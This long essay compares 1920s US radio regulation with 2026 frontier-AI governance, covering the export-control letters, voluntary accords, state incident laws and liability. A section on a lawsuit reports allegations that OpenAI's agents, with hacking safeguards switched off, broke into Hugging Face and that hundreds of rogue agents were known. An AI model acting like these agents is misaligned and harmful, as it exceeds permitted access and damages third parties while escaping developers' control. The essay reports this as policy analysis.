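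A test would therefore begin with another letter like the one of 12 June. Defying it would be far riskier than changing frequency was. A wilful breach of the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute on such exports, can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Large developers also sell to the government and need its cooperation in many other matters. So the most likely challenger is someone who can sue without first disobeying the letter.

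One such challenger, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists its claims that the order exceeded the export statute, the law on economic emergencies and the general law on how agencies must act. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

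The controls lasted 18 days. Intercity had waited almost 15 months from the end of its licence to the appeals court's ruling, and the Supreme Court never decided the matter. An official who can withdraw an order before a hearing can keep the order's legality in doubt for a long time. Courts may still hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief for a court to rule on in time, but the plaintiff must want to continue, and a customer whose service has been restored may not.

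A company that the government left off a list of trusted partners would have a weaker case than Intercity did. Intercity won because the 1912 Act entitled it to a licence. No comparable law entitles anyone to early use of a frontier model, and the June order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

Lawyers disagree about whether a challenge to the letter would succeed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The department has regularly used such private letters to restrict exports of chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the breadth of this one unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies two weak points. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries, including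 Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. However, Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the usual rules for court review of agency action, so a challenger would probably have to show that the department had gone beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

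The government's remaining powers would depend on the reason for the ruling. If a judge found only that the department had cited the wrong rule, it could send a new letter citing the right one. The export statute also lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A ruling that export law does not reach the use of a model inside the United States would weaken the government more, because it would remove much of the threat behind its requests. Officials could still test models that developers offered them, choose what the government buys and prosecute people who use AI for hacking. State laws such as California's SB 53 would still apply, and private lawsuits could continue. OpenAI already faces one over an incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

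The government would keep more authority than Hoover did, since his rested on a single statute and one legal opinion could end it. But it would no longer have a reliable way to stop a release. An essay in War on the Rocks concludes that if the courts require clear authorisation from Congress for such important decisions, only a new statute will last. It proposes a statute that would require the government to prove its case and let restrictions lapse if officials miss their deadlines. The licensing regime in the MONITOR Act would go further.

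### Speed, learning and goodwill

The clearest advantage of informal arrangements is speed. Hoover took two months to put the 1923 plan's frequencies into use, while Congress took five years from the first conference to pass a law. The June order produced a testing framework in 60 days. If the government had waited for a statute, it would have had no agreed procedure when the next model like Mythos appeared.

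Agreements also let officials find out what works before they write it into law. The conferences tried out the broadcast band, the 10 kHz spacing and the separation of large stations from small ones, and the radio commission later kept the band and the spacing. The AI accord could similarly test outside audits of frontier developers' controls, with which nobody yet has much experience. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but concedes that it leaves other questions open.

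Learning of this kind depends on publicity, however. Hoover's frequency lists were public, and so were the complaints about them. Legislators who want to copy or correct the August framework cannot read it. Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these are mostly large companies, and reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Hiding the tests can be justified, since a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That does not justify withholding the names of the participants or the government's legal authority, both of which Protect Democracy requested in August.

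The lack of penalties matters most when keeping a promise would hurt whoever made it. A broadcaster who kept to an assigned frequency lost little as long as everyone else did the same, and listeners could hear at once when somebody cheated. An AI company that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to a rival, and outsiders may not learn for months whether the rival ran its tests properly. Voluntary rules will therefore probably be harder to sustain among AI developers than among broadcasters. Auditors could reduce the problem by publishing their findings, but the December statement does not require them to.

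Both systems also depend on goodwill between officials and companies. Hoover had the goodwill of most of the industry but lost that of one manufacturer. The present administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic well before the June letter, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The dispute led some observers to suspect that the Commerce Department had singled Anthropic out. Whether or not they are right, a published rule that applied to every developer would have given them less reason to suspect this.

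Hoover complained that the success of his voluntary system made legislation harder to pass, and the same may also be starting to happen with AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, greeted it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while the chief executives of Anthropic and Meta called it only a start. Members of Congress are still drafting bills, and the secrecy of the August framework has given them another argument for legislation. But if the companies meet their January deadlines and nothing goes badly wrong, opponents of those bills will be able to ask, as Hoover was often asked, why a law is needed when the voluntary system is working.

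## What the interference of 1926 proved

After Herbert Hoover lost control of licences and frequencies in July 1926, stations could transmit on any frequency they chose. He had been turning applicants away since the previous November, so part of the growth that followed came from a backlog. Orestes Caldwell of the Federal Radio Commission later said that 250 new stations had come on the air. Established stations moved to better frequencies, and some raised their power five- or tenfold. In a speech that the commission reprinted in its first report, Caldwell said that stations in the same city needed 50 kHz between them but were operating with gaps of 20, 10 and even 2 kHz.

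Stations that broadcast between the regular channels did the most damage. A station on 805 kHz spoils reception at three places on the dial, because it causes a whistle on 800 and 810 as well as interfering on its own frequency. The commission counted 129 stations of this kind when the new law took effect in February 1927, more than one in six. It also found 41 stations on or overlapping the six Canadian channels, despite personal appeals from members of the cabinet.

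### How much listeners suffered

These counts are probably about right, because the commission made broadcasters describe their operations under oath. Caldwell's 250 is harder to accept. The country had almost 600 stations in November 1925 and 732 in March 1927, a gain of roughly 150, so his figure can be right only if about a hundred others had closed.

Nobody measured what listeners lost. An official spent several weeks reading 3,000 letters and telegrams to the commission, but the commission admitted that broadcasters had recruited many of the writers to help them win better frequencies. The writers also complained about advertising and about Morse signals from foreign ships, which had little to do with Hoover's loss of power. Radio sales fell sharply between 1926 and 1927, though they grew before and after. In a short research memo, *Dip in Radio Sales from 1926-1927*, Neff (2007) considers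 the Zenith ruling the most likely cause but concedes that there are many candidates. Some buyers may have been waiting for sets that ran on mains electricity, which went on wide sale in 1927. The harm was real, and worst around Chicago and New York, but its size is unknown, and the most vivid descriptions of it come from the commission, which had an interest in justifying its new powers.

The first repairs are better evidence of what radio lacked than the complaints are. In late April 1927 the commission issued temporary permits that put the 129 stations back on regular channels, cleared the Canadian channels and cut the power of some stations in residential districts. Within a week its chairman reported a "most gratifying improvement". The commission had not yet ranked stations by their service to the public, and this first relief came from the power to assign frequencies, which Hoover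 had asked Congress to confirm in 1924. The interference therefore proved that somebody had to assign channels and enforce the assignments, but it did not settle whether stations should get them by order of arrival, by payment or by an official's opinion of their merit.

### Oak Leaves and priority in use

A Chicago court had meanwhile started to protect stations from later arrivals on nearby frequencies. WGN, the Chicago Tribune's station, moved to 302.8 metres (about 990 kHz) in December 1925. According to Moultry's summary of the case, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, WGN had more than 500,000 listeners, and no other Illinois station was close enough on the dial to interfere. The next year a smaller station, WGES, moved to within 40 kHz of WGN's frequency.

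The Tribune sued, arguing that it had used the wavelength first, spent money building up the station and taught the public where to find it. According to another case brief, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Oak Leaves company, which ran WGES, replied that nobody can own a wavelength and that a separation of 40 kHz was enough to avoid interference. In November 1926 the court sided with the Tribune and, according to *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), ordered WGES to stay at least 50 kHz away.

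Under the principle of priority in use, whoever first used a frequency in a place may keep others from interfering with it. Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, collected the precedents for it in *The Law of Radio Communication* (1927). In the western states, whoever first diverted a stream and put the water to use could stop later arrivals from taking it. The first trader to use a trademark could stop rivals from using it in the same market.

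The closest precedents concerned telephones. A power line beside a telephone wire could cause a buzz that drowned out speech, and many courts held that the company that was first in the street had the better right, even without a statute. They disagreed about interference that neither side could avoid. An Oregon court expected the older company to put up with it, while in Pennsylvania the newcomer had to give way. Unavoidable interference was the normal case in radio, since two stations on one frequency cannot both be heard in the same place.

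Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) called the decision "a most acceptable precedent", although it came from a court of limited jurisdiction. The New York station WHN had already hired a former mayor to sue WRNY for causing a whistle in its programmes, and the magazine expected many more suits.

It is uncertain how far this could have gone. Oak Leaves was a trial court's ruling on a temporary order. At a spacing of 50 kHz, only 20 stations fit in one city, and Chicago had more than forty. Consistent rulings would have silenced at least half of them or forced them to share hours, depending on which stations were older. Distance was a worse problem, because signals travelled hundreds of miles at night and a judge in Cook County had little power over a station in Denver. Eight stations on one channel could form 28 pairs of opponents, so 90 such channels would have about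 2,500 pairs. Broadcasters would have settled most of these disputes once a few precedents were clear, but that might have taken a long time. By the time Davis wrote, the western water rule rested on statutes and state constitutions as well as court decisions.

### The resolution of December 1926

Congress limited broadcasting licences to 90 days in a joint resolution listed under 8 December 1926 in *Radio Laws of the U.S* (1931). The resolution also required every applicant to waive, as against the United States, any right to a wavelength based on earlier use or an earlier licence.

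The time limit restored an earlier practice. Davis had told senators in January 1926 that the department's licences ran for only 90 days, but the Acting Attorney General's opinion that July left such limits without legal force. The waiver was new, but the idea behind it predated Oak Leaves. Moss and Fein quote Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska telling the same hearings that he wanted to force any claim of vested right to the surface "now, and not 25 years from now".

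The waiver protected only the government, so it did not obviously stop one station from suing another. But it did prevent a station that won in court from using that victory against a later regulator. That mattered because the government had no power to buy stations out, and a station with a recognised property right might have demanded compensation for losing its channel. The House and Senate still disagreed about who should regulate radio, but they agreed in one short resolution that nobody should acquire a permanent claim in the meantime.

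### Why Congress chose licensing

The Supreme Court gave the official explanation for radio regulation in 1943, in a case NBC had brought against the government. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "the radio spectrum is simply not large enough to accommodate everybody". In his account, stations had chosen their own frequencies before 1927 and interfered with one another, so radio needed regulation as much as cars needed traffic control. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, still gives much the same account, in which regulation in 1927 ended the "chaos on the airwaves" of 1926.

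This explanation assumes that a scarce resource needs an official to share it out. Ronald Coase attacked that assumption in a 1959 article on the Federal Communications Commission. He pointed out that almost everything of value is scarce, including land. If one person grew wheat on a field while another parked cars on it, the field would be as useless as a crowded channel. The usual remedy is to give somebody the right to exclude others and let people buy and sell that right. With clear rights to frequencies, prices would decide between applicants instead of a commission. Coase seems right that the disorder of 1926 was not a fair test of a market, since nobody had such rights then. He treated the 1927 Act as an honest mistake by legislators who faced a strange technology and did not see that property rights would work.

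In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett (1990) accepted Coase's economics but rejected his account of the history. His argument has several parts, some better supported than others.

Good evidence supports Hazlett's first premise, that Congress knew about the property solution and turned it down. Howell wanted to block vested rights before anyone had established them, Senator Clarence Dill spoke of preventing "private ownership of wave lengths", and Davis easily found the legal precedents. Even Hazlett's critics concede that Coase was wrong on this point.

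He also holds that the courts were already solving the problem when Congress stepped in. Moss and Fein cite two scholars who disagree about how strongly Oak Leaves supports this claim. Charlotte Twight objects that Congress was moving towards a law months before the ruling. Hugh Aitken admits that the claim is a lot to rest on one state court's decision, but says that people in the industry discussed the decision widely and that it might have settled the future of broadcasting if other courts had followed it.

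Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the disorder grow in order to force Congress to act, since he neither appealed against the Zenith ruling nor organised voluntary cooperation. This is the weakest part of Hazlett's argument, because the law allowed no appeal and Hoover did urge stations to regulate themselves. But Hoover could have relied on the Intercity ruling and continued assigning frequencies outside Illinois. His decision to give up so quickly is equally consistent with a strategy and with respect for the law.

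One theory is that established stations and politicians struck a bargain in which the stations accepted public-interest duties in return for protection from new competitors, and the politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. Large stations benefited from the licences issued after 1927, which fits the theory but does not show that anyone planned the outcome.

Moss and Fein reply that legislators feared concentrated control over speech. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson of Texas told the House that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another, but if it bought the stations, the public would be helpless. Senator James Couzens of Michigan pressed Davis about Chicago, where people were buying stations and the department routinely transferred the licences, and asked what would stop one company from buying up the district. On this account, Congress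 regulated radio because it was both scarce and politically powerful, and left newspapers alone because they were powerful but not scarce. Frankfurter himself wrote in 1940 that fear of monopoly had spurred Congress to act, so the official explanation was broader than Coase allowed.

Their best evidence against a simple bargain is the ban on foreign control, which let foreigners vote no more than a fifth of a licensed company's shares. The ban reduced the number of possible buyers for every station, so owners interested only in profit would not have wanted it. The speeches are their weakest evidence, because a politician can attack monopoly without giving anything up. They admit that the true motives may never be known. A fear of monopoly also doesn't fully explain the 1927 Act, since Congress could have recognised property in frequencies and limited how many one owner might hold.

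Probably both motives were at work. But Hazlett and his critics agree that property rights could have dealt with the interference, and this matters more for the timing of rules than the motives do. Even defenders of the 1927 Act justify it mainly as a protection for democratic debate. The emergency of 1926 hurried Congress into passing a law, but Congress could have chosen a different one.

### Cities that made their own rules

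These arguments weigh Congress against the courts as the source of radio rules. *Regulation Before Regulation* (Kirkpatrick 2011) adds local governments. In 1923 Atchison, Kansas, where residents had fixed some 300 aerials to electric poles carrying up to 2,300 volts, outlawed unnecessary electrical disturbance of the atmosphere. Boonville, New York, banned the use of X-ray machines between six and ten in the evening except in emergencies. Chicago set up its own radio commission in 1924.

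Minneapolis went further in early 1927, just before the Radio Act passed. Its ordinance required transmitters to move out of the city, with stronger ones farther away, and forbade local stations to broadcast at the same time. The city could cut off electricity to a station that refused to move.

In November 1925 Hoover suggested that Washington divide up the spectrum and regional boards choose the licensees, but the large broadcasters objected. Davis thought it "of small concern to New York or Washington" how many stations Minneapolis had. After 1927 federal law displaced such ideas of regional control. In Whitehurst v. Grimes a federal court struck down a local tax on broadcasters, ruling that all radio communication was interstate, and the radio commission began a legal and publicity campaign against state and municipal rules.

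Kirkpatrick concludes that the 1927 Act displaced working regulation rather than filling a void. This is convincing for household interference, because most of the ordinances dealt with badly shielded appliances and similar equipment, which a town could inspect but Washington could not. It is less convincing for interference between stations. If Minneapolis and Denver had each assigned the same frequency, neither city could have fixed the interference alone. A ban on simultaneous broadcasting would have left Minneapolis with only one station on the air at a time.

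### The Hugging Face lawsuit

Courts and states are now dealing with frontier AI while Congress debates, as they dealt with radio in the winter of 1926. The most prominent case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the hack in a California court (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

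According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off its agents' safeguards against hacking and set them tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. It also alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the break-in or were wilfully blind to it. LASST also alleges in the complaint that the company had known of hundreds of rogue agents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

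A 2025 California statute removes one obstacle, because a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A comparison with Oak Leaves shows that other difficulties remain.

The Tribune sued over its own station, whereas LASST is suing over another company's computers and says that responding to the incident diverted its own work and resources. California's supreme court accepted that kind of injury as grounds to sue in a medical association's 2023 case, so LASST's suit may survive. LASST is seeking an injunction, a court order to stop, and the state's unfair competition law would not give it damages.

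The order in Oak Leaves was also easy to write and to check, because anyone with the right instrument could measure 50 kHz. LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without permission. The law already forbids much of that, and the word "knowingly" invites dispute when an agent does something its developer didn't expect. Davis describes how a court handled this problem when stray current from an electric railway was corroding a water company's pipes. The judge ordered the railway to stop the damage and left it to find a method at its own risk. An order to OpenAI could work the same way if the court dropped the knowledge requirement, but judges may hesitate to make a company answer for every action of software that nobody fully controls.

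Some plaintiffs want far more. The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A judge who granted that request would be making national policy based on the evidence in one case.

### State statutes and federal preemption

People can sue only if they know that harm has occurred. Radio listeners heard the whistle of interference, but outsiders may never learn what an AI agent did inside a company's network, which is why state disclosure laws matter. In September 2026 the leading developers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents, most of them unknown to the public.

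California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's first year, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence, which they present as a way to ease what is in effect the Collingridge dilemma. The law makes companies design and disclose their own precautions and gives officials some ways to check them. The study finds that California still has to settle basic matters, including how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

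As enacted, the law counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Legislators in 2025 pictured an AI emergency as something with casualties, but within a year the most discussed incident had none. The same kind of misdescription weakened the 1912 Act, though it does less harm in a reporting duty because California can widen the duty without taking anything away from anybody.

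New York passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a comparable framework, also inspired by SB 53.

The federal government has tried several times to displace such laws, a step lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can override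 state law, though only where Congress has given it the power.

The most ambitious attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bills before Congress in December leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue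 Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard may join it.

Radio offers less support for preemption than it first appears to. When two cities assign the same frequency, they create a physical conflict that only a higher authority can settle, but differences between states' incident reporting rules mostly create paperwork. A national rule would make sense if dozens of states imposed detailed and contradictory duties on how to train a model, because the burden could then become serious. So far, though, California and New York have required much the same things. A state also has more power over AI than Minneapolis had over distant transmitters, because a developer that wants to do business in California must obey its laws wherever the model runs.

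### Harm that courts can repair

The common law might have coped with radio because interference is easy to trace and does little lasting damage. The victims notice it at once, the offending station broadcasts under its own call sign, and the harm stops when that station changes frequency. WGN's listeners lost some evenings of entertainment before they got their station back.

The Hugging Face break-in was closer to this than to a catastrophe. A hacked company can repair its computers, add up the cost and sue the culprit for it. If developers expect to pay for such damage, they have a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to foresee how the next break-in will happen. Liability suits a young technology in that respect, but it is slow and works only if the victim can trace the attack to the developer.

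The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the developer could ever pay. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

$10 trillion × 0.001 = $10 billion

If the company's entire assets are worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, and its expected liability is

$500 billion × 0.001 = $500 million

It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk justifies. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only as far as insurers will cover it.

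Money is also a poor remedy for some losses, whatever their size. Courts call an injury irreparable when damages cannot make up for it, and they may then issue an injunction before the harm occurs or spreads. But an injunction only helps if a plaintiff sees the danger coming and the defendant can still prevent it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a judge can order the company to take them down but cannot retrieve the copies. If someone has used a model to help make a pathogen, a later verdict against the model's developer will not cure the people already infected.

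State courts can therefore do for many AI harms roughly what the Illinois court did for WGN, provided that victims can learn whom to sue from disclosures required by law. To prevent irreversible harm, a rule has to apply before the developer releases the model, or before training if the danger arises inside the laboratory.

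## How licensing favoured established stations

A rule that applies before release usually requires somebody's permission, and a system of permissions can protect those who already have them. Congress tried to prevent this in radio. *The Radio Act of 1927* (U.S. Congress, 1927) provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and required every licence to state that the holder had no right to the frequency after the licence ran out. Even so, within a few years established commercial stations held most of the clearest frequencies, and more than half of the educational stations had gone off the air.

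### Free licences and past service

Stations paid nothing for their licences, so the Federal Radio Commission could not use price to choose between two applicants for one channel. It compared the applicants instead, according to an August 1928 statement in its *Second Annual Report* (1928). The commission said that perhaps every station gave listeners something, but those that gave least had to make way for those that gave most. To judge this, it would consider an applicant's character, finances and past record. American regulators ranked applicants at hearings until 1981, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*.

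In its third annual report, which Hazlett quotes, the commission said that where two stations had otherwise equal claims, it preferred the one with "the longest record of continuous service". This favoured established stations, because only a station already on the air had a record to show. The commission denied that this created vested rights, because the preference applied only between private stations and the government could still override it.

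Congress banned ownership of radio channels and applicants signed a waiver, but the government could still prefer older stations to newer ones, and it did. The outcome resembled priority in use, the principle behind the Oak Leaves ruling, except that the commission could withdraw the privilege.

Licences also acquired a market value. Stephen Davis of the Commerce Department told senators in 1926 that the department treated a licence as attached to the equipment, so whoever bought a station normally got its channel too. Moss and Fein report that Senator James Couzens did not mind owners selling what they had built but objected to their charging extra for a government licence. The 1927 Act required the commission's written consent to a transfer and set no limit on the price. Hazlett writes that by the 1980s, economists could estimate from station sales that free licences were costing taxpayers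 nearly $1 billion a year.

An auction would have sent that money to the Treasury, but it would probably not have saved the small stations, because a college could not have outbid a newspaper or a department store. The test that the commission used instead of a price is what hurt newcomers.

### General Order 32 and the cost of a hearing

Licences ran for only two or three months at first, which gave the commission frequent chances to refuse a renewal, but it was cautious in its first year. According to *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a paper on the commission's early years, Commissioner Eugene Sykes told Congress that refusing 150 or 200 stations at once would have brought enough lawsuits to tie up almost the whole band. Between July 1927 and March 1928, the commission held 51 hearings for stations that wanted a better frequency, more power or longer hours. It notified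 every other station on the frequency concerned, and in most cases at least one opposed the request.

In May 1928 the commission issued General Order 32, which required 164 of the country's roughly 700 stations to show that they served the public interest. The commission made no specific charges because it held that the burden of proof lay with the applicant. The hearings opened in Washington on 9 July, so a broadcaster in Iowa or Minnesota had about six weeks to prepare a case before travelling there or sending somebody. Fourteen stations sent sworn statements instead. Stations also offered thousands of letters from listeners. The commission refused to admit the letters as evidence but let stations say how many they had and who had signed them.

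| Outcome | Stations |
|---|---|
| No action against the station | 81 |
| Large cut in power | 12 |
| Probation | 4 |
| Survived by merging with another station | 5 |
| Lost its licence by not defending it | 32 |
| Gave up its licence | 4 |
| Lost its licence by the commission's decision | 26 |

Of the 62 stations that disappeared, 36 offered no defence. Of the 128 that did defend themselves, 102 survived, or about four in five. More stations may therefore have been lost because of the trouble and expense of a hearing than because the commission ruled against them. It is impossible to be sure, because the commission had picked stations whose service it already doubted, and some of those that offered no defence may have been failing anyway. The order also covered some spare licences held by larger owners. WLIB, for example, used the same transmitter as the Chicago Tribune's WGN, and the commission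 told the two to combine.

### The Davis Amendment and General Order 40

The commission acted in May because Congress had changed the law in March. Members of Congress from the South and West complained that the commission had favoured large eastern stations, and Representative Ewin Davis of Tennessee proposed quotas. The 1927 Act had divided the country into five zones and called for "fair, efficient, and equitable" service to states and communities. Under the Davis Amendment the commission had to give every zone, as nearly as possible, equal numbers of licences and channels, equal hours of operation and equal total power, and then divide each zone's share among its states by population. Congress also set all five commissioners' terms to end the following February.

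The commission's own figures for June 1928 show how far it had to go.

| Zone | Population (millions) | Stations | Total power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Northeast | 27.4 | 128 | 228 |
| 2, Pennsylvania to Michigan and Kentucky | 28.1 | 112 | 110 |
| 3, South | 28.1 | 116 | 60 |
| 4, Midwest | 26.8 | 206 | 163 |
| 5, Mountain and Pacific states | 11.3 | 134 | 67 |

Dividing the existing power equally would have given each zone about 126 kilowatts, doubling the South's total and cutting the Northeast's by 45 per cent. The commission replied that the South had started with too few stations and had sent in fewer applications. It also pointed out that the same number of stations serves a small zone much better than a large one, and the fifth zone was almost 14 times the size of the first.

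The commission had no new channels to assign, so it could make the zones more equal only by taking something away from the crowded ones. Of the 164 stations named in General Order 32, 91 were in the Midwest and none were in the South. Davis had aimed his amendment at the favoured large stations, but many of the first stations it harmed were small ones in crowded zones.

The commission issued General Order 40 on 30 August 1928, and it took effect on 11 November. The order set aside 40 of the 90 available channels for high-power stations, eight in each of the five zones, with little or no sharing at night. These clear-channel stations could use 25 kilowatts, and up to 50 as an experiment. Another 35 channels went to regional stations of up to one kilowatt, usually two or three to a channel. Stations in all five zones shared most of the remaining 15 channels, where the commission expected listeners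 to hear whistles from interference everywhere except close to each transmitter.

Clear channels made engineering sense because, with night-time interference, a farm far from any city could hear an evening programme only if a strong station had the channel to itself. But a station needed an expensive transmitter to make use of one. The commission gave eight such channels to every zone, which satisfied part of the regional quota while concentrating the audience within each region. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell joked that Congress had "handed us a lemon" and the commissioners had made lemonade. Ira Robinson, the chairman, voted against the plan. He thought Congress had wanted gradual change, and he would have capped power at 10 kilowatts.

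### Network affiliates and educational stations

The two national networks, NBC (founded in 1926) and CBS (founded in 1927), were new when the commission began work. About 6 per cent of stations were affiliated with them in 1927, and about 30 per cent by 1931. Affiliation was more common on the best channels. In a tally of 24 clear-channel stations, 21 had a network affiliation.

The commission denied favouring the networks. It said it had chosen stations for their history, popularity, equipment and obedience to the rules, and that many had joined a network only afterwards. It cited WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, whose power it raised from 250 to 1,000 watts in June 1928 so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home. WEBC then joined a network. The defence is plausible, since networks would seek out stations with good channels, but even if it is true, the networks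 still gained indirectly.

The commission tried once to limit them. In September 1928 it ordered that clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other could not carry the same programme for more than an hour each evening. Listeners protested. Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) records five postponements and then a repeal in December 1929, so the limit never took effect.

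The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 (about 13 per cent of all stations) to 43 in 1933 (about 7 per cent), according to figures Hazlett cites. The total number of stations fell by less than a fifth in the same period. The commission often made colleges share a channel with a commercial station and broadcast only by day, when most adults who might have taken a course were at work.

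Licensing was only one of the reasons college stations closed. The Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924, but many gave up broadcasting before the Federal Radio Commission existed, and the Depression cut college budgets after 1929. Licensing added to these problems because a college with only a few daytime hours had a weaker record to present at its next renewal, and less reason to pay for a lawyer and a better transmitter.

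### Favours, engineering or a wider coalition

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests at the public's expense. Hazlett's account of a bargain between stations and politicians fits much of this record. In 1925 the National Association of Broadcasters proposed that Congress base licences on "convenience and necessity", with due consideration for existing stations, and the commission later did much the same. Louis Caldwell, a lawyer who represented several stations at a commission hearing in April 1928, became the commission's first general counsel two months later.

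But the industry lost some important fights. The association and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the largest radio company, had wanted the Commerce Department to issue licences, but Congress created a commission instead. Both opposed the Davis Amendment, which passed by a large margin. Broadcasters also disagreed among themselves. In the spring of 1928 a group of engineers proposed 50 clear channels, which would have left room for at most 340 stations. The plan would have suited the largest broadcasters, but the association feared for its other members and asked the commission to change as little as possible.

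The commission may have favoured established stations for engineering reasons, without setting out to do so. Stations that could hold their frequency and cover a wide area caused less interference and reached more people, and they tended to be rich. The commission also chose 40 clear channels instead of the 50 that engineers proposed, citing the number of existing stations, which would be surprising if it served only the largest. However, company engineers had dominated its first hearings in 1927. *The Davis Amendment* finds the technical explanation attractive but only partly supported, since the commission went on to adopt a more complicated set of measures. Technical reasoning can justify having clear channels, but it does not show who should get them, and the commission weighed applicants' finances and years of service, which are not engineering criteria.

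Keeping channels scarce had wider support than the choice of stations to fill them. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Decker find that radio manufacturers and listeners also supported the 1927 decision not to widen the broadcast band, long a standard example of capture. They find that the established broadcasters were among the groups least united on the question. According to John (2025), the manufacturers had an interest in the decision because stations on new frequencies might have made their receivers obsolete.

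Hazlett argues, however, that owners of old sets would have lost nothing from a wider band, because they could have gone on hearing the old channels with less crowding. He also mentions a listeners' association in Indiana that wanted engineers to study the use of higher frequencies, so listeners were not unanimous. Moss and Decker still make it hard to blame broadcasters alone for the decision.

The coalition best explains why there were so few places, and engineering best explains why the commission gave so many of them to powerful transmitters. Neither explains why the commission favoured stations with long service, and the case for regulatory capture is strongest there. But the commission may have favoured them simply because refusing a newcomer was easier to defend than removing a station with a large audience.

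### The re-enactment of 1934

In 1934, after seeing seven years of results, Congress carried the radio provisions of the 1927 Act into the Communications Act almost unchanged. Hazlett argued in 2014 that this shows what Congress had intended. If the 1927 Act had been an honest mistake, as Coase believed, or an attempt to stop a few companies from controlling public speech, as Moss and Fein believe, Congress should have corrected it in 1934. Hazlett concluded that keeping the provisions fits the exchange of favours and contradicts both alternatives.

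There is strong evidence that Congress knew what it was doing. In May 1934 the Senate voted 42 to 23 against reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations, so it had considered their decline and decided not to reverse it. Congress was also willing to correct the commission, and had done so within a year over the shares of the South and West.

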